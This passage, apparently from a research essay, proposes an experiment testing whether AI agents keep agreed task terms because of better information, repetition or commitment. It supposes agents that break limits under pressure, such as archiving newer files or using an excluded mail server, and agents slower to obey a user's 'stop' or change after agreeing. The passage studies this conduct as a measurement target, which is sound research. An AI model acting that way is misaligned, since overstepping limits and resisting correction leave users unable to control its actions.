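The simplest explanation is that an agreed task is specified more fully. An agent told to "archive the old logs" may move ten-month-old files when the disk fills up. It looks less persistent than an agent that asked about the cutoff, but it was never told what the cutoff was.

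An agreed task may also be pursued more durably because its constraints are repeated. Typically, the agent asks whether twelve months is enough, the user says twelve months, the plan repeats it and the user approves the plan. The limit then appears in the context three or four times, instead of once as in an order. The reminders in *From Plan to Action* show that repetition can help without any dialogue, and repeating a constraint also makes it more likely to survive compaction. Position matters too, because a limit repeated just before work starts is closer to the actions it governs.

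The remaining explanation is something like commitment, in which the agent keeps to the terms longer because the record shows that it agreed to them. After training, a language model's next step depends on the text in its context and on chance, so a forged agreement would have the same effect as a genuine one with exactly the same text. Taking part can therefore affect the agent's behavior only through the context's record of who agreed to what.

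Such an effect could still be real and useful. Models learn from many texts in which people keep their promises, so "I agreed to leave the mail server alone" may make later restraint more likely than "Leave the mail server alone". An agent that reliably kept its goal for this reason would be committed to it in Cohen and Levesque's sense, whether or not it felt any determination. The effect would also be easy to lose, since a summary that shortened the agreement to "mail server excluded" would keep the limit but omit that the agent had helped set it.

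Agreement could also make an agent slower to accept changes, if it leads the agent to stay consistent with what it said earlier. A user who agreed on twelve months with the agent and later wants six could then meet more resistance than a user who had assigned twelve months.

### A test that separates them

The test would start with real dialogues in which an agent receives an underspecified request, asks questions and agrees on a written specification with a simulated user. The experimenter then gives each specification, word for word, to fresh copies of the same model under different conditions. Every copy given the full terms gets the same steps, which removes the advantage an agent gets from proposing steps that suit its habits.

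| Condition | What the agent has in its context | Full terms | Terms repeated | Record says this agent agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short order | The original request | No | No | No |
| Full order | The final specification as an instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated order | The specification, with each term restated as often as in the dialogue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another agent's dialogue | The dialogue, labelled as a conversation between the user and a different agent | Yes | Yes | No |
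| Own dialogue | The dialogue as it happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five contexts should be equally long, with neutral text making up the difference. The repeated terms should appear at the same distances from the start of the work, and every condition except the short order should end with the same final specification. Otherwise an agent might do better just because it read the limits more recently.

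The difference in durability between the short order and the full order measures the effect of better information, and the difference between the full order and the repeated order measures the effect of repetition. Comparing the repeated order with another agent's dialogue shows whether a conversational format helps, since questions and answers may make the terms easier to understand. The last two conditions differ only in who took part in the dialogue, so a difference in durability between them would be the best evidence for something like commitment.

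Even that comparison could mislead, because models may treat their own messages differently from quoted text. The labels could then change more than who appears to have written the dialogue. The experimenter could add a version of the agent's own dialogue in which it asks the same questions but never accepts the terms, and the user announces them at the end. If the agent pursued the task just as durably in that version, agreement itself would not be the cause.

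Every agent would then face the same pressure at the same steps. The disk keeps filling, a colleague with no authority over the task asks for more space, and the quickest solution is to archive newer files or use the mail server. The pressure has to be strong enough to make some agents give in, because if every agent keeps every term, the conditions will look the same whatever their real effects. Several models from 2025 barely drifted under direct pressure in the stock-trading experiments.

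The work should be long enough that no agent finishes before the last check. Otherwise, fast agents would drop out of the calculation and the remaining runs might not be comparable. Reliably detecting a rise in durability from 80% to 90% would take about 200 runs per condition, spread over many tasks so that the result doesn't depend on log files. The main runs should leave the context intact, because compaction could remove the terms from some runs and not others. A second set with compaction could show whether any benefit remains after the context is summarized.

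In a further set of runs, the user would withdraw the task or change one of its terms halfway through. The experimenter would count how many more files the agent moves after the user says "stop" and how often it applies the old limit after a change. If agents that took part in the dialogue resisted the colleague for longer but also took longer to obey the user, the dialogue would have made them more stubborn rather than more reliable.
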